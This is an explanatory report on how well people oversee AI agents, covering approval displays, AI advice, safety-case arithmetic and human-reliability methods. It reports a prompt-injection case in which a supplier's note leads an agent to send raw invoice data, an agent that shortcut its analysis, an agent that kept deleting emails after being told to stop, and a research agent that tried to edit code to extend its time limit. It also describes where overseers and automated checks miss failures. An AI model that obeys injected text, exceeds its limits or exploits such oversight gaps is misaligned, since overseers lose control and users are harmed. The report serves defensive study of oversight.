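If an agent can work acceptably for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one person can supervise 10 / 2 + 1 = 6 agents. The overseer spends two minutes on each and returns to the first just as its ten minutes run out. This leaves no slack, so if one agent needs four minutes, all the others have to wait.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that estimates of how many drones one operator can handle should include the time drones spend waiting for attention. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't yet realised that it needs help. In their study, the second kind of delay reduced the number of drones one person could handle by 36%, compared with a model that ignored waiting, even though the drones were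 highly automated and the operator only had to deal with exceptions. The same reduction would take an overseer of AI agents from six agents to fewer than four.

Fan-out measures how many agents a person can keep working acceptably, not how many they can keep safe. With six agents, each runs unwatched for ten minutes at a time. A silent failure that begins at a random moment in that period goes unseen for five minutes on average, during which an agent that acts every five seconds takes 60 actions. If the agents instead wait for approval before doing anything irreversible, a busy overseer delays their work but doesn't allow the harm.

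### Slowing the agent and grouping decisions

A pause before risky actions would give the overseer more time, but the takeover and deadline studies didn't test this with live agents. The nearest evidence comes from the puzzles that people had to answer before seeing the AI's advice. With the timer running, these people spent 14 seconds longer on each puzzle than people who saw the advice at the start, and accepted 44% of flawed advice, compared with 59% for the other group.

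The benefit of answering before seeing advice may depend on the person. Swaroop and colleagues also analysed a group who saw advice before answering some puzzles and after answering others. On hard, timed puzzles, answering first raised accuracy from 55% to 70% among the half who accepted flawed advice most often, but it mostly slowed the others down. This analysis was exploratory, so the exact figures may not hold up.

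Having people answer before they see the AI's solution adds time and makes them work on the problem themselves. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) had people screen luggage x-rays under time pressure. An automated aid reduced the harm from time pressure only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. Delays alone look less promising, since they didn't help people find rare targets in the search experiments described earlier. An agent's overseer could also answer first, by saying what the next step should be before seeing the command the agent proposes.

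Grouping several decisions could save time too. Suppose an overseer needs 60 seconds to catch up with what an agent is doing and 20 seconds to judge each request. Handling five requests together would take 160 seconds, compared with 400 if they arrived separately. The overseer could spend some of the saved time reading the requests more carefully, or could approve all five with one click.

The evidence on grouping is indirect. Claude Code users reject whole plans far more often than single permission prompts, but plans differ from prompts in other ways too. Zhou and colleagues came closer to testing grouping when they compared checking schedules, but they measured completion time, not how many mistakes people missed.

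## Explanations, activity logs and AI advice

An overseer with plenty of time still has to work out what the agent is doing and whether it is acceptable. A product can help by showing more of the agent's activity, explaining its choices, or adding an AI's opinion. Any of these can make a failure easier to see, but it can also make people more likely to accept whatever the agent has done.

### More facts and better arrangement

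The November 2026 approval study by Hossain and colleagues tested two displays besides the plain prompt and the organised display. Across the four displays, 80 unpaid volunteers made 960 decisions. In one scenario, a user told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note then led the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it asked to send to the auditor.

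The four displays gave the volunteers different amounts of help with such a request:

- The plain prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The detailed prompt added specifics such as the exact file and recipient.
- The full log added the user's instructions and the agent's earlier steps in order of time.
- The organised display contained the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect: the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Volunteers had to decide for themselves whether this broke the instructions.

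| | Plain prompt | Detailed prompt | Full log | Organised display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Acceptable requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

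Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points between the plain prompt and the organised display, and adding facts accounted for 22.5 of those points. Volunteers also approved fewer acceptable requests, but they became better at telling acceptable requests from unsafe ones, with pooled d′ rising from 1.26 to 1.45, then 1.60, then 1.77.

The full log and the organised display differ only in arrangement. Volunteers approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 with the organised display. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the organised display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the arrangement may have helped a lot or not at all. The median decision also seemed to be about five seconds faster with the organised display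 (interval 0.1 to 11 seconds).

People spent 22 seconds longer on each request with the full log than with the plain prompt, which would add nearly 19 minutes to a session with 50 requests. Someone who gets a new prompt every ten seconds could not keep up, so a full log is practical only if the agent asks rarely and about important actions.

The organised display did not help when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each display. The sample is small, but a single sentence may be too short to explain how forbidden data passed through three or four files.

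This display also relies on software to find the relevant steps, and the volunteers saw only correct statements. In a separate test, the software detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported missing evidence for the other six. When the record of the agent's actions was incomplete, the software's detection rate for multi-step violations fell from 86% to 64%. An overseer who relies on the summary might approve a violation that the software missed, even if they would have noticed it in the raw log. Hossain and colleagues recommend deliberately showing people wrong summaries in the next study.

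### Reading a web agent's trace

The risk is greater if a summary repeats the agent's own account of its work, including its mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising a web-browsing agent. It displays the agent's plan, a description of each action, and screenshots. Twelve employees of a large technology company took part in each study.

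In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, listing a website's tuna appetisers, and calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Among completed attempts, the final result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten appetiser lists and ten of 12 aquarium calculations. These figures depend on how often the agent made mistakes as well as how often participants failed to correct them, so they are not miss rates.

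In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the child's price and used an estimate. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. In the one failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items in the basket, although the browser showed only two. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

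Participants also differed over what counted as correct. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed wanted to use the average, the highest price, or weekend prices only. One participant received five of the six tuna recipes and called that "probably good enough." Several changed their goals after seeing what the agent had found. An overseer whose standards change can approve work they would have rejected earlier, even if they overlooked nothing.

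The participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three kinds of summary for finished runs. These were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly in 9 of 23 cases with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the linked text and 15 of 23 with the checklist. The researchers tested each summary on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People also spent the most time on wrong answers when they used the checklist.

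People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. One said that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical." But an agent can carry out a sensible plan badly. A good plan for the wholesaler's agent is to find the current customers, draft an email and send it. A flowchart of those steps would look fine even if the search had wrongly returned 4,000 names.

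In the last study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full trace and compared this display with the original one. Twelve new participants judged four finished answers with each display, two right and two wrong. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
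| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Time taken when recognising a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught no more errors with the new display. They were about 40 seconds faster at catching them, but with so few cases this could be due to chance. Accuracy rose slightly, only because people rejected correct work two fewer times.

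The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less confident than people who accepted a right one, so an employer could have used their confidence to decide which runs to check again. With the new display, people were equally confident in the right and wrong answers they accepted. This result is based on 11 missed errors per display, and its confidence interval only just excludes no effect.

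The checklist may have caused the false confidence. It put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent claimed to have met, even when the claim was wrong. People also tended to check parts with a clear answer, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. But the study may understate how much the new display can help. Participants could use a web browser, and many did the task themselves, which would reduce the difference between any two displays.

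Longer traces can also make an overseer too suspicious. Chen and colleagues tested AI overseers, not people, and found that each increase in detail raised the odds of rejecting correct work by about 44%.

### When an explanation makes checking easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain, although those who accept wrong answers are often described as lazy or too trusting. On this account, an explanation should reduce overreliance, which means accepting wrong answers, only if it makes checking easier.

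A simple version of this argument is that checking pays when

p × h × L > k

where p is the chance that the agent is wrong, h is the chance that the check reveals the mistake, L is the loss it would prevent, and k is the cost of checking. Suppose one of the wholesaler's runs in 100 contains a $500 mistake, and a check finds it 80% of the time. The check is worth up to $4. If the wholesaler's time is worth $1 a minute, reading a log for ten minutes is a waste, but reading one line with the number of recipients is not.

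If only one run in 1,000 contains such a mistake, the check is worth 40 cents, or 24 seconds of the wholesaler's time. Explanations therefore have to become quicker to check as agents become more reliable, or sensible people will stop reading them.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their argument in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only its suggestion, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall, so people could find the error by following it.

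In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, people who saw the highlighted path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Following a line through a large maze is much easier than solving it, but a small maze is easy to solve without the line.

The other studies varied the remaining parts of the calculation. Highlighted paths reduced overreliance more than written directions such as "left, up, right", which people had to trace through the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned more for a correct answer. This supports the suspicion that Anthropic's testers were less careful guarding someone else's code than people would be guarding their own.

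This argument can explain why earlier experiments found that explanations didn't help. Vasconcelos and colleagues discuss one by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Even explanations written by humans had this effect. One task was to answer questions about a passage. Checking the explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage, so many people treated the explanation as another reason to believe the answer.

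The maze studies are a favourable test of explanations, because every wrong suggestion came with one that exposed the mistake. Agents' explanations often don't expose their mistakes. If the wholesaler's agent writes that it has "checked the recipient list", the wholesaler can't see the error from that statement. A link to the list, with a count of 4,000 beside it, would expose the error in seconds. The organised approval display linked its statements to recorded events in this way. The Microsoft checklist also had links to evidence, but people who saw a green tick had an easy reason not to follow them.

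### Advice from an AI

An AI can also judge the agent's work and advise the overseer. The overseer still makes the decision, whereas Anthropic's automated check blocks commands by itself. Advice works best if people keep finding the errors that the AI misses.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* with 416 people and 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI, such as whether a model was being deceptive or an agent's plan was unsafe. At least three people answered each question in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's answer.

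Some groups worked without help. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short reason. A third set worked through smaller questions that Google's Gemini had created and mostly answered in advance. The table shows how often the groups were right, split by whether the model working alone was right. The percentages for questions the models got right are calculated from the paper's other results.

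| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate answers from Sonnet** | | |
| Questions Sonnet got right | 76% | 84% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| **Smaller questions from Gemini** | | |
| Questions Gemini got right | 78% | 89% |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| All questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |

Help from Sonnet hardly changed the groups' overall accuracy, but it made them much less useful as a check on the model. Of the roughly 1,370 questions Sonnet got wrong, groups without help answered about 500 correctly, compared with about 280 for groups with help. Groups with help made up for most of that loss by agreeing with Sonnet more often when it was right, which doesn't help catch its errors.

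When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its candidates was right, people choosing from the list picked the right one 11% of the time in a set of questions about lying and 16% of the time in a set about emotional conversations, which is worse than picking at random. The list was in random order and didn't show Sonnet's preference, so people weren't simply choosing the top answer. Either the reasons given for the wrong answer were more persuasive, or the same features of the question misled both the model and the people.

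In one group of questions, which comes close to an overseer's task, people judged whether detailed plans for agents that act in the physical world were safe. Groups without help judged 89.7% of the unsafe plans correctly, compared with 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. Accuracy on safe plans improved with help, which suggests that the help made people more willing to approve plans.

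A single overseer would probably do worse than these groups. If three people each judge 80% of unsafe plans correctly and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote will be correct for about 90% of them.

Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational, because they collected the judgements with and without help in separate studies and can't establish that people were randomly assigned. Only 11 people judged the plans without help, averaging about 175 judgements each, so a few careful people could account for the difference. The paper also classifies questions by the answer the model gave when working alone, which could differ from the advice people saw. On two sets of factual questions, the models could search the web when working alone but not when advising.

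Medical experiments provide better evidence that bad advice causes errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial with 44 doctors, diagnostic accuracy was 73.3% among those who received flawed recommendations from a chatbot and 84.9% among those whose recommendations contained no errors. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). All the doctors had training in AI, so training alone doesn't prevent these errors.

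Experience makes people less likely to follow wrong AI advice, but doesn't prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
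|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice, so part of each gap may reflect how much the correct suggestions helped. Still, all three groups did about equally well with correct suggestions, and experience mattered mainly when the AI was wrong. An employer who measured accuracy only when the AI was right would see little reason to use experienced overseers.

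AI advice can make people's judgments more accurate. In the *EduPanel* study, 12 experts rated teaching videos on a five-point scale, then saw the AI's ratings and reasons and could revise their own. Where the researchers had not planted errors in the AI's ratings, the experts' average distance from the reference rating fell from 0.87 points to 0.73. Some of that improvement may just be agreement with the AI, because the researchers had used its comments when setting the reference ratings. The researchers had warned the experts to verify the AI's ratings and not copy them, and the experts could partly tell when the AI was wrong. Given one planted error and one sound rating, they would agree less with the planted error about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

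### Forming a view first

The experts in that study rated each video before seeing the AI's opinion. Researchers call this cognitive forcing because it makes people think about a problem before they can rely on an AI. Other versions make people wait before they see an explanation.

Several earlier results support having people form their own judgement before they see an AI's advice. In the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people with a timer accepted flawed advice less often if they had already given an answer of their own. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which doctors, like laypeople, deferred more to an AI if they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement.

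But people who resist bad advice may resist good advice too. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing made people less likely to accept an AI's suggestions, right or wrong. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which suggestions improved doctors' diagnoses when given before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. In signal detection terms, answering first may change how readily people object to an AI more than how well they recognise its mistakes.

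A trial published in November 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), found no benefit. In the trial, 48 participants classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw an AI's verdict before hearing each recording. The other half gave their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the verdict.

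The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. They then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and zero. In the last block, the image of the sound also came from a different recording, which was another sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI verdict in the last block was wrong, so accuracy there is the share of the AI's errors that participants caught. People who saw the AI's verdict first caught 64.6% of its errors, and people who answered first caught 52.1%. The 12.5-point gap could be due to chance, since a 95% confidence interval calculated from the reported averages runs from about −2 to 27 points. The trial therefore doesn't show that answering first did harm, but it makes a large benefit in that block unlikely.

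The people who answered before seeing the AI's verdict did not get worse at judging the recordings by themselves as the AI deteriorated. Their final answers became less accurate because they abandoned correct first answers after seeing the verdict. They also became less confident in their first answers over the experiment, although those answers were still as accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that people who disagreed with a supposedly excellent AI doubted themselves instead of the AI.

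That was reasonable for any single recording, given what the researchers had told them. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time. If they disagree and their errors are independent, the AI is eight times as likely to be right. The doctor should overrule it only after finding evidence that the AI has become less accurate.

Answering first does produce such evidence. The same doctor would disagree with the AI about three times in ten if it were 90% accurate, and about three times in four if it were always wrong. Yet only three of the 24 people who answered first said afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable, the same number as in the other group. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 33% of those who answered first said they had noticed a decline, compared with 42% of the others. People seem to be bad at keeping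 count of disagreements, but software could easily do it for them.

The type of task may also explain why the studies disagree. Someone who has worked through one of Swaroop and colleagues' logic puzzles has reasons for their answer and can use them to test the AI's answer. A doctor who has listened to a faint heart murmur has only an impression, which is easy to give up. An agent's overseer faces both kinds of task. The wholesaler can check the customer records to prove that 4,000 recipients are too many, but has no similar way to prove that an email's tone is wrong.

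Another approach is to show people the evidence without the AI's conclusion, so that they can't defer to it. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw its search results but not its verdict. The organised approval display is similar, because it shows what an action would do but not whether the user should refuse it. However, a permission prompt has to show the agent's proposed action, which is itself a kind of verdict.

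An overseer also can't work out a complete answer before every step without doing much of the agent's work. It would take less effort to decide before the run what would count as a failure, such as an email to more than 200 people. But people may abandon that judgement as readily as the doctors abandoned theirs, and participants in Yan's permission study often did. A limit set in advance is more likely to be followed if software enforces it than if the overseer has to remember it when the prompt appears.

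## What the error rates mean for a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A company that wants to let an agent change its live databases might write one, and might claim in it that a person will stop the agent before it does serious harm. That claim rests on six premises:

1. The failure is visible before the harm happens.
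2. The overseer looks at the evidence.
3. The overseer recognises the failure.
4. The overseer acts in time.
5. The stop works.
6. The overseer's misses are independent of those of other safeguards.

The person stops the failure if premises 1 to 5 all hold. Premise 6 matters because most companies also have automatic safeguards, and a person adds protection only by catching failures that those safeguards miss.

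### Objections and replies

Some failures don't show in the result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes an agent that had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the lab's tolerance, and the researchers at first believed the agent had succeeded.

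They found the shortcut when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer, so the failure was visible to anyone who looked at the right record. A safety case can therefore limit its claim to failures that appear in evidence the overseer will see before the harm occurs. The wholesaler's safety case could cover emails sent to too many people, provided the prompt shows the number of recipients, but it would have to exclude subtler faults in the price list.

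Overseers may not look even when the evidence is on the screen. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point run it without permission checks or told it not to ask again about shell commands. Reading everything is also rarely practical. In one study that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east.

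The company can reply that it will ask for approval only before irreversible actions, which are rare, and that staff can't switch those prompts off. Fewer prompts would reduce the overload, but people could still approve the remaining ones by habit. The company would have to plant failures among those prompts to find out whether staff catch them.

An attentive person can also misjudge what they read. Volunteers still approved 24% of unsafe requests with the best display that Hossain and colleagues tested. The company could choose overseers with more expertise, or set explicit limits, such as a ban on emailing more than 200 people. But if software enforces the limit, the safety case should credit the software rather than the person.

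People who see that something is wrong don't always intervene. Perez recounts how a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and two briefly pulled at him. The danger was plain and nobody needed permission to press the marked stop button, but nobody pressed it until a transit employee arrived. The man died ten days later.

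A permission prompt is safer than a stop button when the overseer hesitates, because the agent waits for approval, whereas the escalator kept running. This advantage doesn't extend to harm that builds up through actions that need no approval.

Stops can also fail, as when the safety researcher's agent went on deleting emails. An agent may even change a limit that its developers set. Passi and Singh describe how The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI, ran over the time allowed for its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend the limit. Premise 5 is still the easiest to establish, because engineers can put the control where the agent can't reach it and test it hundreds of times without relying on anyone's attention.

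### How the chances multiply

The overall chance of a stop is the product of the chances at each step, where each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded:

P(stopped) = P(visible) × P(looks) × P(recognises) × P(acts in time) × P(stop works)

If each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time, the overseer stops only 59% of failures. Stopping 90% of failures would require each step to succeed about 98% of the time, and stopping 99% would require about 99.8%.

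In the silent-defect experiment, participants tested for a task-specific risk in 56% of tasks. Those tests produced evidence of the defect 88% of the time, participants recognised the evidence 86% of the time, and they repaired 87% of the defects they recognised. All four steps therefore succeeded in about 37% of tasks, although three of them had success rates above 85%.

Suppose the wholesaler's prompt shows 90% of serious failures, the wholesaler reads 80% of prompts and acts in time 90% of the time, and the stop button works 95% of the time. These four rates are assumptions. If the wholesaler recognises failures as often as people did in the experiment with the organised display (76%), the overall catch rate is 47%. A perfect stop button would raise it to 49%, while reading every prompt would raise it to 58%.

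Most published catch rates cover several steps. The 13.6% rate that Anthropic measured already includes testers who never read the command, so multiplying it by a separate probability of reading the command would count that failure twice. But experiments with permission prompts usually guarantee that the failure is visible and that a refusal works. In its safety case, a company has to show that both are true of its own system.

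### Do people catch what the software misses?

The testers and Anthropic's automated check judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands, so their results make it possible to test premise 6.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked and only 5.2% of those it allowed. If the two sets of errors were independent, these rates would be about the same. The 5.2% figure is based on only six refusals, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, but a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in 100.

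Adding a person to the check therefore raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' errors had been independent of the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the check's misses instead of six, and the joint rate would have reached 90.5%. Multiplying the two miss rates in a safety case would give 9.5% as the share of dangerous commands that get past both safeguards, but the actual figure was 10.4%.

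The most likely explanation is that some commands looked harmless to both. Session length can't explain it, because the check's block rate was the same in short and long sessions. Anthropic doesn't break down the results by command, so nobody outside the company can tell which kinds of danger both missed.

In everyday use, the errors could overlap even more, because someone who knows that software has screened every command has a reason to read less carefully. The announcement describes testers reviewing prompts, not what a check had already let through.

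The check's benefit also depends on whether users can overrule it. Testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the check blocked. If users could overrule blocks and did so at that rate, the two safeguards together would stop only 13.0% of dangerous commands, slightly fewer than the testers stopped without the check. Users would probably be more cautious after seeing a block, though the experiment didn't measure this.

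After some blocks in Anthropic's product, Claude may ask the user directly for permission to go ahead. But the check is designed never to approve a few kinds of action, such as sending secrets or private code outside the company. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave the automatic mode or run the command themselves.

### Proving that misses are rare

Suppose a company wants to claim that its overseers miss fewer than 1% of failures. It can plant failures and count the misses, but a short test is weak evidence. An overseer who misses 5% of failures still has about a 60% chance of catching ten out of ten.

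To support a claim at 95% confidence, a perfect score has to be unlikely for anyone whose true miss rate is as high as the limit. If m is that limit and n is the number of planted failures, the condition is

(1 − m)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For a limit of 1%, n has to be at least 299.

| Miss rate to rule out | Planted failures needed, with none missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
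| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single miss raises the number needed for the 1% claim to 473, and two misses raise it to 628. The test is also hard for good overseers to pass. An overseer whose true miss rate is 0.5% has only about a 22% chance of catching 299 failures in a row.

The planted failures also have to be rare enough for the test to resemble real work. If one prompt in 100 is a planted failure and each prompt takes ten seconds, a test with 299 failures takes about 83 hours. At one in 1,000, it takes about 830 hours. A company could divide these hours among many employees, but the result would then describe the average employee, and one person in a large group could approve everything without changing it much.

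Repeating the same test provides less evidence than running different tests. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to attack its models with instructions hidden in web pages and other content. With the automated check running, none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, this result would rule out a success rate above about 0.4%. But the firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If every repeat of a scenario would have ended the same way, the result rules out only rates above about 4%.

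Existing studies of human overseers do not come close to supporting a claim of a 1% miss rate. With the organised display, volunteers approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests, which supports a claim that their miss rate is below about 32%. Even this bound assumes that the decisions were independent, although each volunteer made six of them. A company's test would also have to include acceptable actions to measure false stops.

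### From planted failures to real ones

A low miss rate on planted failures applies to real failures only if they resemble the planted ones. Miss rates can vary widely with the type of failure. The automated check missed 11% of the testers' dangerous commands but 98% of the actions that exceeded users' earlier consent in the study by Li and colleagues.

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions, and Anthropic used the results to improve the check. The check's miss rate on these attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns readers not to treat the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary use, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

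People's miss rates probably vary at least as much. Suppose the company proves that its overseers miss only 1% of failures of the kinds it planted, but one real failure in ten is of a kind nobody thought to plant. If overseers miss half of those, their overall miss rate is 5.9%. The company could reduce this problem by basing planted failures on real incidents and near misses, reporting the miss rate for each kind separately, and limiting its claim to the kinds it tested.

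A capable agent's failures may also not be random, in which case they could be concentrated where overseers are least likely to notice them.

### How much credit engineers give a person

Process engineers have long had to decide how far to rely on an operator to respond to an alarm. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2008) reproduces the 2003 edition of IEC 61511-2, international guidance for chemical plants and similar sites. A 2016 edition has replaced it. The 2003 edition allows a plant to claim that an operator's response reduces a risk by up to a factor of 10 without meeting the full standard for safety systems. To claim more, the plant has to design everything involved to that standard, including the sensor, the alarm, the human response and the operator's equipment.

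A factor of 10 means that the safeguard fails at most one time in ten. A plant can claim this factor only if it documents the correct response, trains the operator, and leaves enough time to act. The alarm's sensor also must not control the process if losing that control could create the danger. An overseer who relies on an agent's own summary does not meet this last condition, because one mistake can corrupt both the agent's action and its summary.

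Nuclear engineers estimate human error in more detail. One well-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980). According to *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course by Kelly and Boring (2009) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an analyst divides a job into small tasks and looks up an error probability for each. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities for stress, task type and experience, raises them where one error makes another more likely, and adds up the probabilities of all the paths to failure.

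Kelly and Boring also describe SPAR-H, a simpler method based on THERP. It starts with an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosing the problem and 0.001 for carrying out the response. The analyst multiplies each probability by factors for the conditions. For example, the factor is 10 if the time is barely adequate and 0.1 if there is extra time. If the time is inadequate, the error probability is 1, so a safety case using SPAR-H could not count on an overseer who had nine seconds to save a database.

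The starting figures would be far too optimistic for someone hurrying through permission prompts. Suppose an analyst decides that this overseer has barely enough time (×10), a poor display (×10) and a moderately complex problem (×2), for a combined factor of 200. With three or more adverse conditions, SPAR-H uses a formula that keeps the probability below 1:

0.01 × 200 / (0.01 × 199 + 1) = 0.67

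This gives a miss rate of 67%, compared with the 55% that Hossain and colleagues measured with a plain prompt and the 86% among Anthropic's testers. Another analyst might choose different factors, and the method was designed for power plants. But it doesn't support assuming that a hurried overseer will have the 1% error rate of a nuclear operator in good conditions.

| | Miss rate | Factor by which risk falls |
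|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 86.4% | 1.2 |
| Plain prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | 55.0% | 1.8 |
| Case-by-case approval (Yan) | 40.4% | 2.5 |
| Organised display (Hossain and colleagues) | 24.2% | 4.1 |
| Most credit for an alarm response outside the full process-safety standard | 10% | 10 |
| SPAR-H starting point, both parts together | 1.1% | 91 |

None of the agents' overseers would qualify for a factor of 10. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, since they hadn't trained for a known alarm with a documented response. Training and practice can make people very reliable. In a study of NRC simulator examinations, nuclear operators failed only 45 of 4,071 critical tasks (1.1%). But the researchers warned against drawing direct conclusions about real accidents from examination results, and the same caution applies to an overseer's score on planted failures.

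Neither field treats safeguards as independent by default, either. In an example from the process guidance, two identical safety systems each reduce a risk by a factor of about 3,300. Claiming a combined factor of ten million would be wrong, because shared technology or a shared design mistake could disable both. Different designs and physical separation make such failures less likely.

If the chance of an error by itself is P, then under SPAR-H the chance after an earlier, related error is (1 + 19P)/20 for low dependence, (1 + 6P)/7 for moderate dependence and (1 + P)/2 for high dependence. With moderate dependence, a second reviewer whose error rate is 1% when working independently would miss about 15% of what the first reviewer missed. With high dependence, the second reviewer would miss about half.

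The testers missed 86.4% of all dangerous commands. By these formulas, their miss rate for commands that got past the automated check would have been 88% under moderate dependence and 93% under high dependence. It was actually 95%. The formulas describe successive human errors, so applying them here is only an analogy, but the result suggests that a safety case should assume strong dependence unless tests show otherwise.

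### What the EU requires

Under the current text of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*), providers will have to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Systems count as high-risk mainly because of how they are used, as with software that screens job applicants. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

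As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

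These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, the law firm Cooley (2026) reports. Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the December 2027 date is for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III.

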